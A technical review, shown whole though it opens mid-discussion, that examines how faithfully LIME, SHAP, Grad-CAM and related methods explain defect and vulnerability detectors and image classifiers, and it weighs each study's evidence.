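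Wang and colleagues define the key part of a program as the smallest part that is both sufficient, meaning that the model makes the same prediction from it alone, and necessary, meaning that the prediction changes when it is removed. In the function above, with lines as the smallest pieces, even this stricter definition selects lines 2 and 3 for both detectors. Neither line qualifies alone, because it is not sufficient if the detector needs both lines and not necessary if either line is enough. Only the results for the single lines show which case applies.

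They require both conditions because of a model that correctly predicted the name `addItem` for a Java method. The method's last line logged the message "Add item", and the model still predicted `addItem` when given only that line. But removing the line from the full method hardly changed any of the model's probabilities. A search that tested only whether lines were sufficient would have presented the log message as the explanation.

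### LINE-DP

Wattanakriengkrai, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2020) describe LINE-DP, the best-documented use of LIME for marking lines, in *Predicting Defective Lines Using a Model-Agnostic Technique*. It is based on the token design. They wanted to mark individual lines because a warning about a whole file is of limited use. In the defective files they studied, typically only 1.2 to 2.5 per cent of the lines were defective. On the smallest dataset, training a model to classify single lines took more than two days, and the model found less than 1 per cent of the defective lines.

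LINE-DP therefore classifies files and derives the lines afterwards:

1. Strip punctuation from each file and count how often each token occurs.
2. Train a logistic regression on these counts to predict whether a file is defective.
3. For each file with a predicted probability above 0.5, run LIME to score its tokens.
4. Keep the 20 tokens with the highest positive scores as "risky tokens".
5. Mark every line that contains at least one of them, and rank the lines by how many they contain.

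The model's input is only token counts, so masking a token can't break any syntax. A file without `buf` is an ordinary input, although a file missing half its vocabulary is still unusual.

Wattanakriengkrai and colleagues tested LINE-DP on 32 releases of nine Java systems. They counted a line as defective if a later bug fix changed it. In one setting, they trained and tested on different files from the same release, and in the other, they trained on one release and tested on the next. The medians were similar:

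| | Same release | Next release |
|---|---|---|
| Defective lines marked (recall) | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Clean lines marked (false alarm rate) | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Defective lines found in the top 20% of lines | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Clean lines read before the first defective one | 16 | 9 |
| Correlation between marks and defects (MCC) | 0.05 | 0.04 |

LINE-DP finds defective lines only a little better than chance. In a file of 1,000 lines with 20 defective ones, its recall of 0.61 and false alarm rate of 0.47 would mean about 12 correct marks and 461 false ones, so roughly one marked line in 39 would be defective. Marking 47 per cent of the lines at random would find 47 per cent of the defective ones on average. Someone who read only a fifth of the lines would find 27 per cent of the defective ones with LINE-DP, compared with an average of 20 per cent if the lines were chosen at random. The six other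 methods in the study found between 17 and 22 per cent.

The advantage looks larger on the study's combined measure, which is the distance from a perfect result (a recall of 1 and no false alarms), so lower is better. LINE-DP scored 0.44, and the six other methods scored between 0.52 and 0.70. But tossing a coin for every line would give a recall and a false alarm rate of 0.5 each, and a distance of 0.50, which is better than all six. Most of them did badly because they marked few lines. Wattanakriengkrai and colleagues also used this measure to set the number of risky tokens at 20.

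*Explainable AI for Software Engineering* (Tantithamthavorn, Jiarpakdee and Grundy, 2020), a magazine article for practitioners, illustrates the approach with a single highlighted line and a "line risk score" of 0.74. It repeats the 61 per cent figure but reports the false alarms only indirectly, by saying that developers need not check 52 per cent of clean lines. In the experiments, LINE-DP typically marked about 90 lines per file, so a developer would see many more marked lines than the illustration shows.

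In one example from the study, LINE-DP correctly marked the line `runtime.getErr().print(msg);` because it contains the risky token `runtime`, which occurred in 30 of the 33 defective files in the training data. The mark therefore means that the line contains a token that was common in previously defective files. The logistic regression does not take into account how the line uses `runtime`, and it would give the file the same probability if its lines were reordered. Wattanakriengkrai and colleagues found that common tokens such as Java keywords cause many of the false alarms, and that LINE-DP misses some defective lines because they contain only rare tokens.

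### A check that needs no bugs

None of these figures shows whether LIME explained the file classifier faithfully, since they compare the marks with defects and not with the classifier. In this case, however, the correct explanation is available. A logistic regression has the form

log-odds(x) = b + w₁c₁ + … + w_Mc_M

where cⱼ is the count of token j in the file and wⱼ is its weight. Removing the token lowers the log-odds, which are the logit of the prediction, by exactly wⱼcⱼ. If `node` has a weight of 0.05 and occurs 16 times, it contributes 0.80, while a token with a weight of 0.30 that occurs once contributes 0.30. A program can calculate all these products and sort them without drawing a single random sample.

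Comparing LIME's 20 tokens with the 20 largest products would test LIME directly. The sizes would differ because LIME explains the probability rather than the log-odds, but the two lists should largely agree. Any disagreement would come from LIME's sampling, its kernel or its choice of units. A long file can contain hundreds of different tokens, so sampling noise could affect which ones LIME picks.

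Wattanakriengkrai and colleagues compared LINE-DP with a list based on the weights alone: the 20 tokens with the largest standardised weights in the whole model, which are the same for every file. LINE-DP found 22 per cent more of the defective lines in the top fifth within releases, though its correlation with the defects was 9 per cent lower. This shows some benefit from adapting the list to each file, but the products wⱼcⱼ also change with the file. There is little reason to use LIME on a linear model, except to find out how well LIME works.

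### Explanations of different models

JITLine, by Pornprasit and Tantithamthavorn, applies a similar token-based design to commits, batches of changes that developers submit. In *Explainable Software Defect Prediction* (2021), Shin, Aleithan and colleagues cite JITLine and LINE-DP among the tools that had adopted methods such as LIME, and question whether such methods are reliable enough for this use.

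They tested LIME and BreakDown, a method that adds up the contributions of features one after another, on file classifiers for the same nine Java systems. The features were software metrics, such as the number of commits or the length of the file. For each file that two classifiers both flagged, they compared the top ten features in the two explanations:

| What differed between the classifiers | Shared features, LIME | Shared features, BreakDown |
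|---|---|---|
| Resampling of the training data | 61% | 71% |
| Type of classifier | 56% | 64% |
| Release used for training | 52% | 59% |
| Project used for training | 48% | 51% |

These overlaps show less agreement than they appear to, because the classifiers used only 22 to 27 features each, and two random lists of ten features would share 37 to 45 per cent of their entries on average. When the classifiers came from different projects, LIME's lists were only slightly more alike than random ones.

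Shin and colleagues conclude that LIME and BreakDown are unreliable, but their experiment doesn't quite support this because they never held the classifier fixed. Two classifiers can flag the same file for different reasons, and faithful explanations of them should differ. For one file, LIME's explanations of a logistic regression and a decision tree shared two of ten features, which could be accurate if the two models work very differently. Measuring LIME's own instability would require running it several times on one classifier. The results are still a warning to developers who treat an explanation as information about the code, since retraining the detector may produce a different list for the same file.

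In a second test, Shin and colleagues read the bug reports for 90 correctly flagged files and found that none of the explanations matched the cause of the bug. One file had bugs because of a wrong variable and a wrong condition, but LIME's explanation listed metrics such as the file's 11 commits. They call this expected, because a wrong condition cannot appear in a list of metrics. The failure therefore comes from using metrics to explain the predictions, and a perfectly faithful method that used them would have done no better.

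### Marks compared with known vulnerabilities

In *Beyond Fidelity*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested ten explanation methods on seven neural detectors of security vulnerabilities, using units that can point to the faulty code. Four of the detectors work on graphs of the program and three on sequences of tokens. They used LIME and SHAP to explain the three sequence detectors. The data came from SARD, a collection of test programs with known weaknesses, and the Fan dataset, which contains functions from real open-source projects.

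For vulnerable functions that a detector had correctly flagged, Cheng and colleagues measured how far the detector's score fell when they altered the highest-ranked tokens. They also measured coverage, the share of the tokens in the repaired lines that appeared among the highest-ranked ones. The table below gives the results for the top seven tokens, and its last column shows the coverage that a perfect list of seven tokens would reach.

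| Detector and data | Fall in score: LIME | Fall in score: random | Coverage: LIME | Coverage: SHAP | Coverage: random | Coverage: perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenLSTM, SARD | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| SySeVR, SARD | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| VulDeePecker, SARD | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| TokenLSTM, Fan | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
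| SySeVR, Fan | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| VulDeePecker, Fan | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.23 |

The tokens LIME marked clearly affected the detectors' scores, since altering them lowered the score far more than altering random tokens did. But they were hardly more likely than random tokens to lie in the repaired lines, and for two detectors on real code they were no more likely. In all six rows, SHAP has the higher coverage, while LIME produced the larger fall in the score (SHAP's falls ranged from 0.14 to 0.64).

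The simplest explanation is that these detectors rely largely on code outside the repaired lines and that LIME finds some of it. The fall in the score is only moderate evidence for this, because altered code differs from the code the detectors were trained on. Cheng and colleagues altered one to three random tokens or statements at a time and examined the changes that made a detector stop flagging the code as vulnerable. Depending on the detector, 43 to 90 per cent of these changes touched no line connected with the vulnerability. Many random changes will miss the vulnerability because most lines in a function are unrelated to it, but a detector that had identified the bug should still flag the function after such a change.

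The methods for graph detectors, which included a version of Grad-CAM, did no better overall. The graph detector Reveal correctly flagged a function in the download tool curl whose fix changed `len -= cut` to `len -= cut + 1`. None of the five graph methods marked that line, and their highlights differed from one another.

Wang and colleagues tested the attributions against the statements that their own method had found to be sufficient and necessary for a model's prediction. They studied four models of code, including CodeBERT, a language model trained on programs. The decisive part of a program was never longer than fifteen tokens and was often a single variable name. SHAP and Integrated Gradients frequently gave high scores to other tokens. For the method `addItem`, none of the five tokens that Integrated Gradients ranked highest belonged to the decisive statement. This comparison relies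 on the model's own predictions rather than a list of bugs, so the attributions are the more likely problem here, assuming that the code a model "used" is the code that was sufficient and necessary for its prediction.

### Transformer detectors

The detectors in Cheng and colleagues' study predate the wide use of language models for code. In *Evaluating Line-Level Localization Ability of Learning-Based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025) tested three detectors built on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The three were fine-tuned versions of CodeBERT and CodeT5-Small, and LineVul, which is also based on CodeBERT. All are small compared with the code models of 2026, so the exact figures may not carry over to them.

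Pintore and colleagues didn't use LIME. They computed the relevance of each token from attention weights in the first and last layers, from Integrated Gradients, and from AttnLRP, a method that passes the output backwards through the network in shares. They added up the relevance of the tokens in each line and rescaled the sums to between 0 and 1. Their measure, Detection Alignment, compares these values with the known vulnerable lines:

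DA = Σ min(rₗ, gₗ) / Σ max(rₗ, gₗ)

Here rₗ is the relevance of line l, and gₗ is 1 if the line is vulnerable and 0 otherwise. A value of 1 would mean that all the relevance lies on the vulnerable lines and that each has the full value.

They trained each detector on three datasets in turn and tested it on BigVul, which Cheng and colleagues call the Fan dataset. LineVul and CodeT5-Small, trained on BigVul itself, reached F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.93, but their alignment was only between 0.08 and 0.12. Detectors trained on Devign, an older dataset with many wrong labels, had much lower F1 scores, between 0.10 and 0.13, but about the same alignment, between 0.09 and 0.14.

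Pintore and colleagues conclude that lines outside the vulnerability drive most of the correct warnings. They may well be right, but their measure makes the mismatch look worse than it has to. For example, a function of 30 lines might have one vulnerable line with a relevance of 1, while every other line has 0.2. A developer would see one dark line in the right place, but the alignment would be only 1 / (1 + 29 × 0.2), or about 0.15, which is still higher than any value in the study. The study also doesn't report the alignment for randomly assigned relevance, so it is hard to tell how far 0.1 is from chance.

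Two details lower the scores further. The detectors read only the first 510 tokens of a function, and 426 of the 1,055 vulnerable test functions were longer, so some vulnerable lines may never have reached the model. A function that the detector missed also counts as zero. Detectors trained on a third dataset, PrimeVul, had F1 scores of at most 0.29, which helps explain why they had almost no alignment (0.01 or less).

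In one function with an unsafe call to `strcpy`, CodeBERT trained on Devign put little relevance on that line and much more on others, including a call to `memcpy`. Among Devign's 10,018 vulnerable samples, `strcpy` appears in 36 and `memcpy` in 766. Pintore and colleagues suspect that the detector learned to associate `memcpy` with vulnerability. To confirm this, one would also need to know how often `memcpy` appears in safe code and whether renaming the call changes the score.

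### Is the explainer wrong, or the detector?

When the marked line isn't the buggy one, either the explanation or the detector may be at fault, because a faithful method will mark the wrong line if the detector relied on it. Coverage and alignment scores are low in both cases, so readers can't tell from them which is at fault.

Cheng and colleagues found good evidence against the detectors that doesn't depend on any explanation method. They took vulnerable SARD functions that the detectors had flagged and repaired them by hand in new ways. If the official repair enlarged the source buffer, for example, they might copy fewer bytes instead. The detectors recognised only 10 to 32 per cent of these repaired functions as safe, 55 to 87 percentage points worse than on the official repairs. They had apparently learned to recognise the official repairs rather than what makes a copy dangerous.

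DeepWuKong, another of the detectors, replaces variable names with placeholders such as VAR1 and VAR2. A preprocessing fault gave the same variable different numbers in the vulnerable and repaired versions of the code. When Cheng and colleagues changed the numbering, DeepWuKong misclassified both versions. A faithful explanation of the original prediction might therefore have marked only placeholders, and a reviewer would probably have blamed the explainer rather than the detector.

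Cheng and colleagues retrained some detectors on pairs of functions that differed in little except the repaired lines. For the sequence detector TokenLSTM, the coverage of the top seven tokens rose from 0.18 to 0.23 for LIME and from 0.21 to 0.34 for SHAP. Retraining changed the detector but not the explanation methods, so the rise suggests that the explanation methods did not cause the whole mismatch. But most of the repaired tokens remained unmarked, and Cheng and colleagues don't settle how much of the remaining mismatch is due to the detectors and how much to the explanations.

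The explanation methods are also part of the problem. The five methods that disagreed about the curl function were explaining the same prediction by the same detector, so they can't all be faithful unless they measure different things.

The list of known bugs can also be wrong. Cheng and colleagues cite a study that found labelling errors in 20 to 71 per cent of cases in real-world vulnerability datasets. Even accurate labels depend on a choice about which lines count as buggy. A developer could fix `greet` by adding a length check above line 3, without changing any existing line. An answer key built from changed lines would then list no lines for `greet`, although the overflow happens on line 3.

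For a single warning, a developer can often separate the two explanations with a few extra runs of the detector. Repairing the buggy line is a better test than deleting it, because the result is normal code that compiles. The developer can then rewrite the marked line without changing what it does, for example by renaming a variable throughout the function, and compare the scores:

| Score after repairing the buggy line | Score after rewriting the marked line | Likely reading |
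|---|---|---|
| Falls | Hardly changes | The explanation missed what the detector relied on |
| Hardly changes | Falls | The detector relied on something other than the bug |
| Falls | Falls | The detector relied on both, and the explanation is incomplete |
| Hardly changes | Hardly changes | Either may be enough alone, or neither matters |

The last row is the "either enough" case again, and changing both lines together would settle it. The first row needs care because a harmless rewrite may preserve whatever the detector was responding to in the marked line. A single repair also isn't enough evidence that the detector detects the bug itself. Most of the detectors in Cheng and colleagues' study would have passed with the official repair and failed with another that was just as good, so the developer should try at least two repairs.

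## How Grad-CAM draws a heat map, and where the map can mislead

With SHAP and LIME, someone has to choose the units and how to mask them. Grad-CAM avoids both choices because its units are the cells of a grid that the network already computes, and it masks nothing. But it averages gradients over the whole grid, which can colour parts of an image that had no effect on the score.

### From feature maps to a heat map

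A convolutional layer slides filters, which are small grids of numbers (often 3 × 3), over its input. At every position, the layer multiplies the filter's numbers by the values underneath and adds up the products. An operation called ReLU then replaces negative results with zero. The results from one filter form one feature map, which has high activations wherever the input resembles the filter's pattern. Filters in early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, while those in later layers can respond to parts of objects, such as ears. Pooling steps between the layers shrink the grid. VGG-16, the classifier in many of the early experiments, turns a picture of 224 × 224 pixels into 512 feature maps of 14 × 14 cells.

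Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because its feature maps can represent parts of objects and still have a spatial layout. The fully connected layers that follow, in which every output depends on every input, lose that layout. Grad-CAM takes these steps:

1. Run the image through the network and keep the last feature maps.
2. Choose a class and compute the gradient of its logit with respect to every activation in those maps.
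3. Average the gradients within each channel, which gives one weight per channel.
4. Multiply each feature map by its channel's weight and add up the results cell by cell.
5. Replace negative sums with zero.
6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image and rescale the values for display.

Step 3 gives the weights, and steps 4 and 5 give the map:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

L(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

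Here y is the logit, Aₖ(i, j) is the activation of channel k in row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells in the grid. ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a network has a grid of only 2 × 2 cells and two channels. The first responds to pointed ears and the second to wheels, and the class is "cat". With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Cell | Ears: activation | Ears: gradient | Wheels: activation | Wheels: gradient | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
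|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 8 | 8 |
| Top right | 1 | 2 | 3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Average gradient | | 2 | | −1 | | |

The channel weights are 2 and −1, so the top left cell gets 2 × 4 − 1 × 0 = 8. After rescaling, this cell has the strongest colour, the bottom right cell has a quarter of its strength, and the other two have none. The top right cell contains some evidence for a cat, but the wheels outweigh it.

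Selvaraju and colleagues justified removing negative values mainly by how well the resulting maps located objects. When they left ReLU out, the share of ImageNet photographs in which the map failed to locate the object rose from 59.65 to 74.98 per cent. This is a good reason to use ReLU for finding objects, but it doesn't show that the negative evidence was unimportant to the classifier.

### CAM and Guided Grad-CAM

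Grad-CAM generalises Class Activation Mapping (CAM), which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2016. CAM works only on networks with a particular ending. Global average pooling first reduces each feature map to its average, and a single fully connected layer then computes the logit from those averages. Leaving out a constant, the logit is

y = Σₖ wₖ × (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j) = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ [Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j)]

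where wₖ is the layer's weight for channel k. The two forms differ only in the order of the sums. The expression in square brackets is the CAM map, so the average of the map is the logit itself.

In such a network, raising an activation in any cell of channel k by 1 raises the logit by wₖ/Z, so Grad-CAM's weight αₖ is also wₖ/Z. Rescaling the map removes the factor 1/Z, so Grad-CAM draws the CAM map with its negative values set to zero.

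To use CAM on VGG-16, researchers had to change the network's final layers and retrain it, which raised its classification error from 30.38 to 33.40 per cent. Grad-CAM doesn't require this change, and it can also explain answers to questions about a picture. The two methods locate objects about equally well. Grad-CAM's localization error was slightly lower for the network's top-ranked class (56.51 against 57.20 per cent), while CAM's was lower over the top five classes (45.14 against 46.41 per cent).

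A 14 × 14 map can show where the cat is, but not whether its stripes mattered. Selvaraju and colleagues get finer detail by combining Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation, an older method that carries gradients back to individual pixels. At each ReLU, Guided Backpropagation keeps only positive gradients at positive activations. They enlarge the Grad-CAM map and multiply it by the result. The product, Guided Grad-CAM, highlights the tiger cat's stripes, ears and eyes and leaves out the dog beside it.

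Forty-three people looked at pictures made with Guided Grad-CAM or with Guided Backpropagation alone, and chose which of two objects each picture depicted. They were right 61.23 per cent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44 per cent with Guided Backpropagation. Guessing would be right half the time, so even the better result is modest.

The fine detail is also weak evidence of what the classifier used. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, cite earlier findings that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image and that Guided Grad-CAM still produces convincing pictures when a network's parameters are random. The sharp stripes may therefore come from the photograph, whether or not the classifier used them.

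### What the averaging step hides

With CAM's type of network, averaging the gradients loses nothing, because they are the same in every cell of a channel. In other networks they can differ. The simplest example has one channel and two cells. Both activations are 3, and the score is twice the first activation:

| | First cell | Second cell |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient | 2 | 0 |
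| Grad-CAM (average gradient × activation) | 3 | 3 |
| HiResCAM (the cell's own gradient × activation) | 6 | 0 |

The average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM marks both cells equally, although no change to the second cell could affect the score. Draelos and Carin identified this problem and proposed HiResCAM, which multiplies each activation by its own gradient before adding up the channels:

L(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ [∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)] × Aₖ(i, j))

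Averaging the gradients can also hide evidence. If two cells have gradients of 2 and −2 and activations of 3 and 1, the score is 4, but the average gradient is zero and the Grad-CAM map is blank. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient, which gives 6 and −2, so only the first cell is coloured.

Whether the two methods agree at the last convolutional layer depends on what follows it:

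| What follows the last convolutional layer | Do the maps agree? | Which map is certain to show the cells that raise the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Global average pooling and one fully connected layer (ResNet, GoogLeNet, DenseNet) | Always | Both |
| One fully connected layer without pooling | Not in general | HiResCAM |
| Several fully connected layers (VGG-16, AlexNet) | Not in general | Neither |

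HiResCAM's guarantee follows from algebra. With a single fully connected layer, the logit is a constant plus the sum of every activation times its weight, and the gradient of the logit with respect to each activation is that activation's weight. HiResCAM's values before ReLU therefore add up exactly to the logit minus the constant. This sum satisfies local accuracy, with a grid of zeros as the reference input.

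The objection to averaging therefore doesn't apply to an ordinary ResNet if Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer. At earlier layers, the gradients in a channel can differ between positions. Draelos and Carin had to remove the pooling step from a ResNet and a DenseNet to compare the two methods.

They then showed people 250 pairs of maps from the altered ResNet. For most kinds of object, people found the Grad-CAM map bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For dogs, people judged Grad-CAM's map more focused in 53 per cent of answers and HiResCAM's in 26 per cent. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly better with outlines of the objects. HiResCAM's maps are exact for this network, so the less faithful method looked more plausible. In one photograph, Grad-CAM highlighted only a potted plant, while HiResCAM showed that the network had also used other parts of the image.

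On chest CT scans, Grad-CAM made a network look as if it had relied on the wrong organ. The network had found two lung abnormalities, and HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, but Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (2021) lists published medical studies whose Grad-CAM maps could mislead in the same way, because their networks end in several fully connected layers or the researchers applied Grad-CAM at other layers.

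### CAM methods as approximate Shapley values

Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, uses game theory to describe the difference between the two methods. The players are the cells of the grid, and an absent cell has activations of zero. Exact Shapley values would take too many runs to compute, so Cai replaces the score with a linear approximation based on the gradients at the actual activations. Under this approximation, a cell adds the same amount to the score regardless of the order in which cells are added, so that amount is its Shapley value. It equals the sum of the cell's activations times their gradients, which is the cell's HiResCAM value before ReLU.

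Grad-CAM uses the channel's average gradient instead, so its values are generally not Shapley values, even for the approximate score. Cai sees some benefit in this, because a single cell's gradient can be noisy or close to zero, while the activations keep the image's layout.

The link to Shapley values depends on how well a straight line approximates the score. The approximation is exact if a single fully connected layer follows the feature maps, but it can fail completely with more layers. Suppose the score is the sum of two activations, capped at 3, and both activations are 3. Either cell alone is enough for the full score, so each has a Shapley value of 1.5. But the score is already at its cap, so the gradients are zero and both Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give a blank map. Cai's own method, ShapleyCAM, adds a second-order term to account for curvature. It typically improved the explanations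 in tests on 12 networks, but it would not help here because the score is flat around the actual activations.

### A network that cannot use part of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network for which part of the correct explanation is known in advance. They trained a version of VGG-16 on ImageNet but fixed at zero all the weights connecting the bottom nine rows of the 14 × 14 feature maps to the next layer, so the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows cannot affect the score. The network still had the right class among its top five for 87.0 per cent of images, compared with 90.4 per cent for the same network without this restriction.

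They also prove that a much simpler network with random weights can be expected to have the problem. If this network's convolutional layer has more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive wherever the image is not completely black, including the part the network can't use.

To test the trained network, they made 200 images with two animals of the same class, one in the upper part and one mostly in the blocked strip. Half were joined photographs and half came from an image generator. Each map's score was the square root of the sum of the squared values in the strip, divided by the same quantity for the whole map. Grad-CAM averaged 22.7 per cent on the joined photographs and 21.6 per cent on the generated images. Of the seven other CAM methods, six also coloured the strip and HiResCAM scored zero.

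Grad-CAM put much less colour on the strip than a uniform map, which would score 49 per cent on this measure, but any colour there is false. Someone who saw both animals highlighted would conclude that both had contributed to the answer. The experiment shows that such errors occur in a trained network with realistic accuracy. It can't show how common they are in ordinary networks, which have no blocked strip to check against.

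HiResCAM is inaccurate in a different way on the same network. Its maps are blank over the bottom 61 per cent of the image, although only the bottom 24 per cent has no influence on the output. The maps leave out too much because each cell depends on far more of the image than the patch it covers in the display. The last usable row of cells appears over pixel rows 65 to 80, but its activations depend on pixels as far down as row 170. A map can therefore show exactly which cells the network used and still be wrong about which pixels influenced the output.

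### What the original experiments showed

In their 2016 paper, Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM's faithfulness by comparing its maps with occlusion maps, which they made by covering one square of the image at a time and recording how much the score changed. They measured how similarly the two maps ranked the parts of the image, using a rank correlation where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Over 2,510 images, the average correlation with the occlusion maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation.

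The Grad-CAM paper concludes that Grad-CAM is more faithful than the existing methods, but its figures support this ranking only weakly. Grad-CAM's correlation of 0.254 with the occlusion map is low, and CAM needs a modified network, so its correlation was measured on a different classifier. The occlusion map is also an imperfect standard, because it changes with the size of the square, and a photograph with a blank square is unlike the images the classifier was trained on.

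The best-known use of Grad-CAM is on a classifier that distinguished doctors from nurses. Selvaraju and colleagues trained it on 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. It did well on other pictures from the search engine but reached only 82 per cent accuracy on a more balanced test set. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the classifier often mistook female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors. In the training set, 78 per cent of the pictures of doctors showed men and 93 per cent of the pictures of nurses showed women. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors, while keeping the number of pictures the same, accuracy rose to 90 per cent. In their examples, the new maps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

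The pattern of mistakes independently confirms that the maps pointed to a real fault. The rise in accuracy is weaker evidence for Grad-CAM, because balanced training data would probably have improved accuracy on a balanced test set whatever the maps had shown. Counting the men and women in the training pictures would also have revealed the imbalance, but only if someone had thought to do it.

In another experiment, 54 people compared explanations of VGG-16 and of AlexNet, a less accurate classifier, for pictures that both had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favoured VGG-16, their ratings averaged 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation. The explanations evidently contained some information about which classifier was better, but people may simply have preferred whichever one looked more plausible.

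### A cat map for an image classified as an airliner

Selvaraju and colleagues also tested Grad-CAM on an adversarial image, a photograph altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. The original showed a dog and a cat, and VGG-16 assigned a probability of 0.40 to "boxer" and 0.1 to "tiger cat". For the altered copy, it assigned more than 0.9999 to "airliner", about 10⁻²⁰ to "boxer" and about 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ to "tiger cat". The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the right animals.

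They call this robustness to adversarial noise. It also means that a map does not measure how strongly the network predicts a class. One reason is that Grad-CAM explains a class's logit, but the class's probability also depends on the logits of all the other classes, so it can fall sharply while the class's own logit stays the same. The probabilities in this example imply that the "airliner" logit was about 37 higher than the "tiger cat" logit, but the "tiger cat" logit may hardly have fallen.

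The other reason is the display. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, give the usual formula for rescaling a map:

displayed value = (L − min L) / (max L − min L)

The formula uses each map's own minimum and maximum, so the brightest point is always 1. In the 2 × 2 example, the values 8, 0, 0 and 2 become 1, 0, 0 and 0.25. A map with the values 0.08, 0, 0 and 0.02 would look the same. The formula can also exaggerate trivial differences. A map with the values 5.0, 5.0, 5.0 and 5.1 becomes one bright cell on an empty background.

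A bright map for "tiger cat" therefore shows which parts of the image Grad-CAM ranks highest for that class, but not whether the network considers a cat likely. To see why the network answered "airliner", a reader would need the map for that class. Cai argues that a good method should not focus on the cat or the dog when explaining the class that the network considers least likely, which in his example is an orchid.

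The values before rescaling contain more information. In one test, Selvaraju and colleagues produced maps for a network's top five classes and rejected a class if the highest value in its map was below a threshold. They counted a success when a map pointed to the right object or when they rejected a class that was absent. Grad-CAM succeeded in 70.58 per cent of cases, compared with 60.30 per cent for a competing method. Showing the unscaled maximum and the class probability next to the map would avoid much of the confusion.

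### Layer and resolution

Grad-CAM can be applied at any convolutional layer, and the heat map depends on which layer is chosen. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the deepest layer usually gave the best-looking maps and that earlier layers located objects less well. In a ResNet with 200 layers, maps from neighbouring layers were mostly similar, with larger changes where the network reduces the resolution of its feature maps. A map's appearance is a poor basis for choosing a layer, because a user who tries several layers and keeps the map that best fits the object is selecting for plausibility rather than faithfulness.

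The deepest layer is also the coarsest. In VGG-16, each cell of the grid covers 16 × 16 pixels in the display. The usual ResNets have a final grid of 7 × 7 cells for an image of this size, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. Enlarging the grid blends neighbouring values, which gives the coloured areas soft edges, so these edges don't show a gradual decline in importance. Selvaraju and colleagues mention bicycles as too thin for a 14 × 14 map to capture.

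In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026), two versions of a classifier identified pituitary tumours with more than 94 per cent accuracy, but the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the tumour in fewer than 13 per cent of cases. Less than 6 per cent of the map's total value lay on the tumour. Low resolution may contribute to this result. As with the code detectors, either the classifiers or the maps may be at fault. According to the study, its results don't establish whether other features contributed to the predictions.

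Sometimes the map is clearly uninformative. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applied Grad-CAM to a ResNet with added attention modules, trained to sort faults on silicon wafers into nine classes. Almost the same red area appeared in the upper left corner for every wafer, whatever the class. Such a map can't explain why the network classified one wafer differently from another. Some other maps were almost entirely dark. An engineer who looked at a single wafer might have taken the red area for the fault, so it helps to compare maps of several inputs before interpreting any of them.

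### Vision transformers

A vision transformer has no convolutional feature maps, so a programmer who wants to use Grad-CAM has to choose something else inside the network to take their place. The transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch as a token, a list of numbers. Layers of self-attention then mix information from all the tokens, and an additional class token gathers the information for the prediction.

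One common solution treats the patches as cells and the positions in each token's list of numbers as channels. *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays Using Deep Neural Network* (2025) does this. It averages the gradients over all patches to get one weight per channel, computes the weighted sum of the channels for each patch, removes negative values and arranges the results in a grid. Other versions use the attention weights between tokens as feature maps.

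Wall and colleagues describe six places in each layer to take the activations from, and two ways of averaging the gradients. For ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer with 12 layers, that gives 144 possible maps of the same image and class. They drew many of these maps for a photograph of a terrier. Some highlighted the dog, some highlighted the background, and some looked almost like a negative of the expected map. Wall and colleagues warn that researchers could choose the most convincing map, even unintentionally, and that readers would have no way to tell.

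Grad-CAM can produce an empty map if it takes activations from too late in a vision transformer. A standard vision transformer computes its class scores from the class token alone, so after the last attention step the patch tokens can no longer affect the scores, and their gradients are zero. The pneumonia study takes activations from the end of the last block, and *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) takes them from the normalisation step after that block. Both choices can work in networks that average their patch tokens to make the prediction, but in a standard vision transformer they would produce an empty map. The widely used library pytorch-grad-cam takes activations from just before the last attention step, where the patch tokens still affect the scores.

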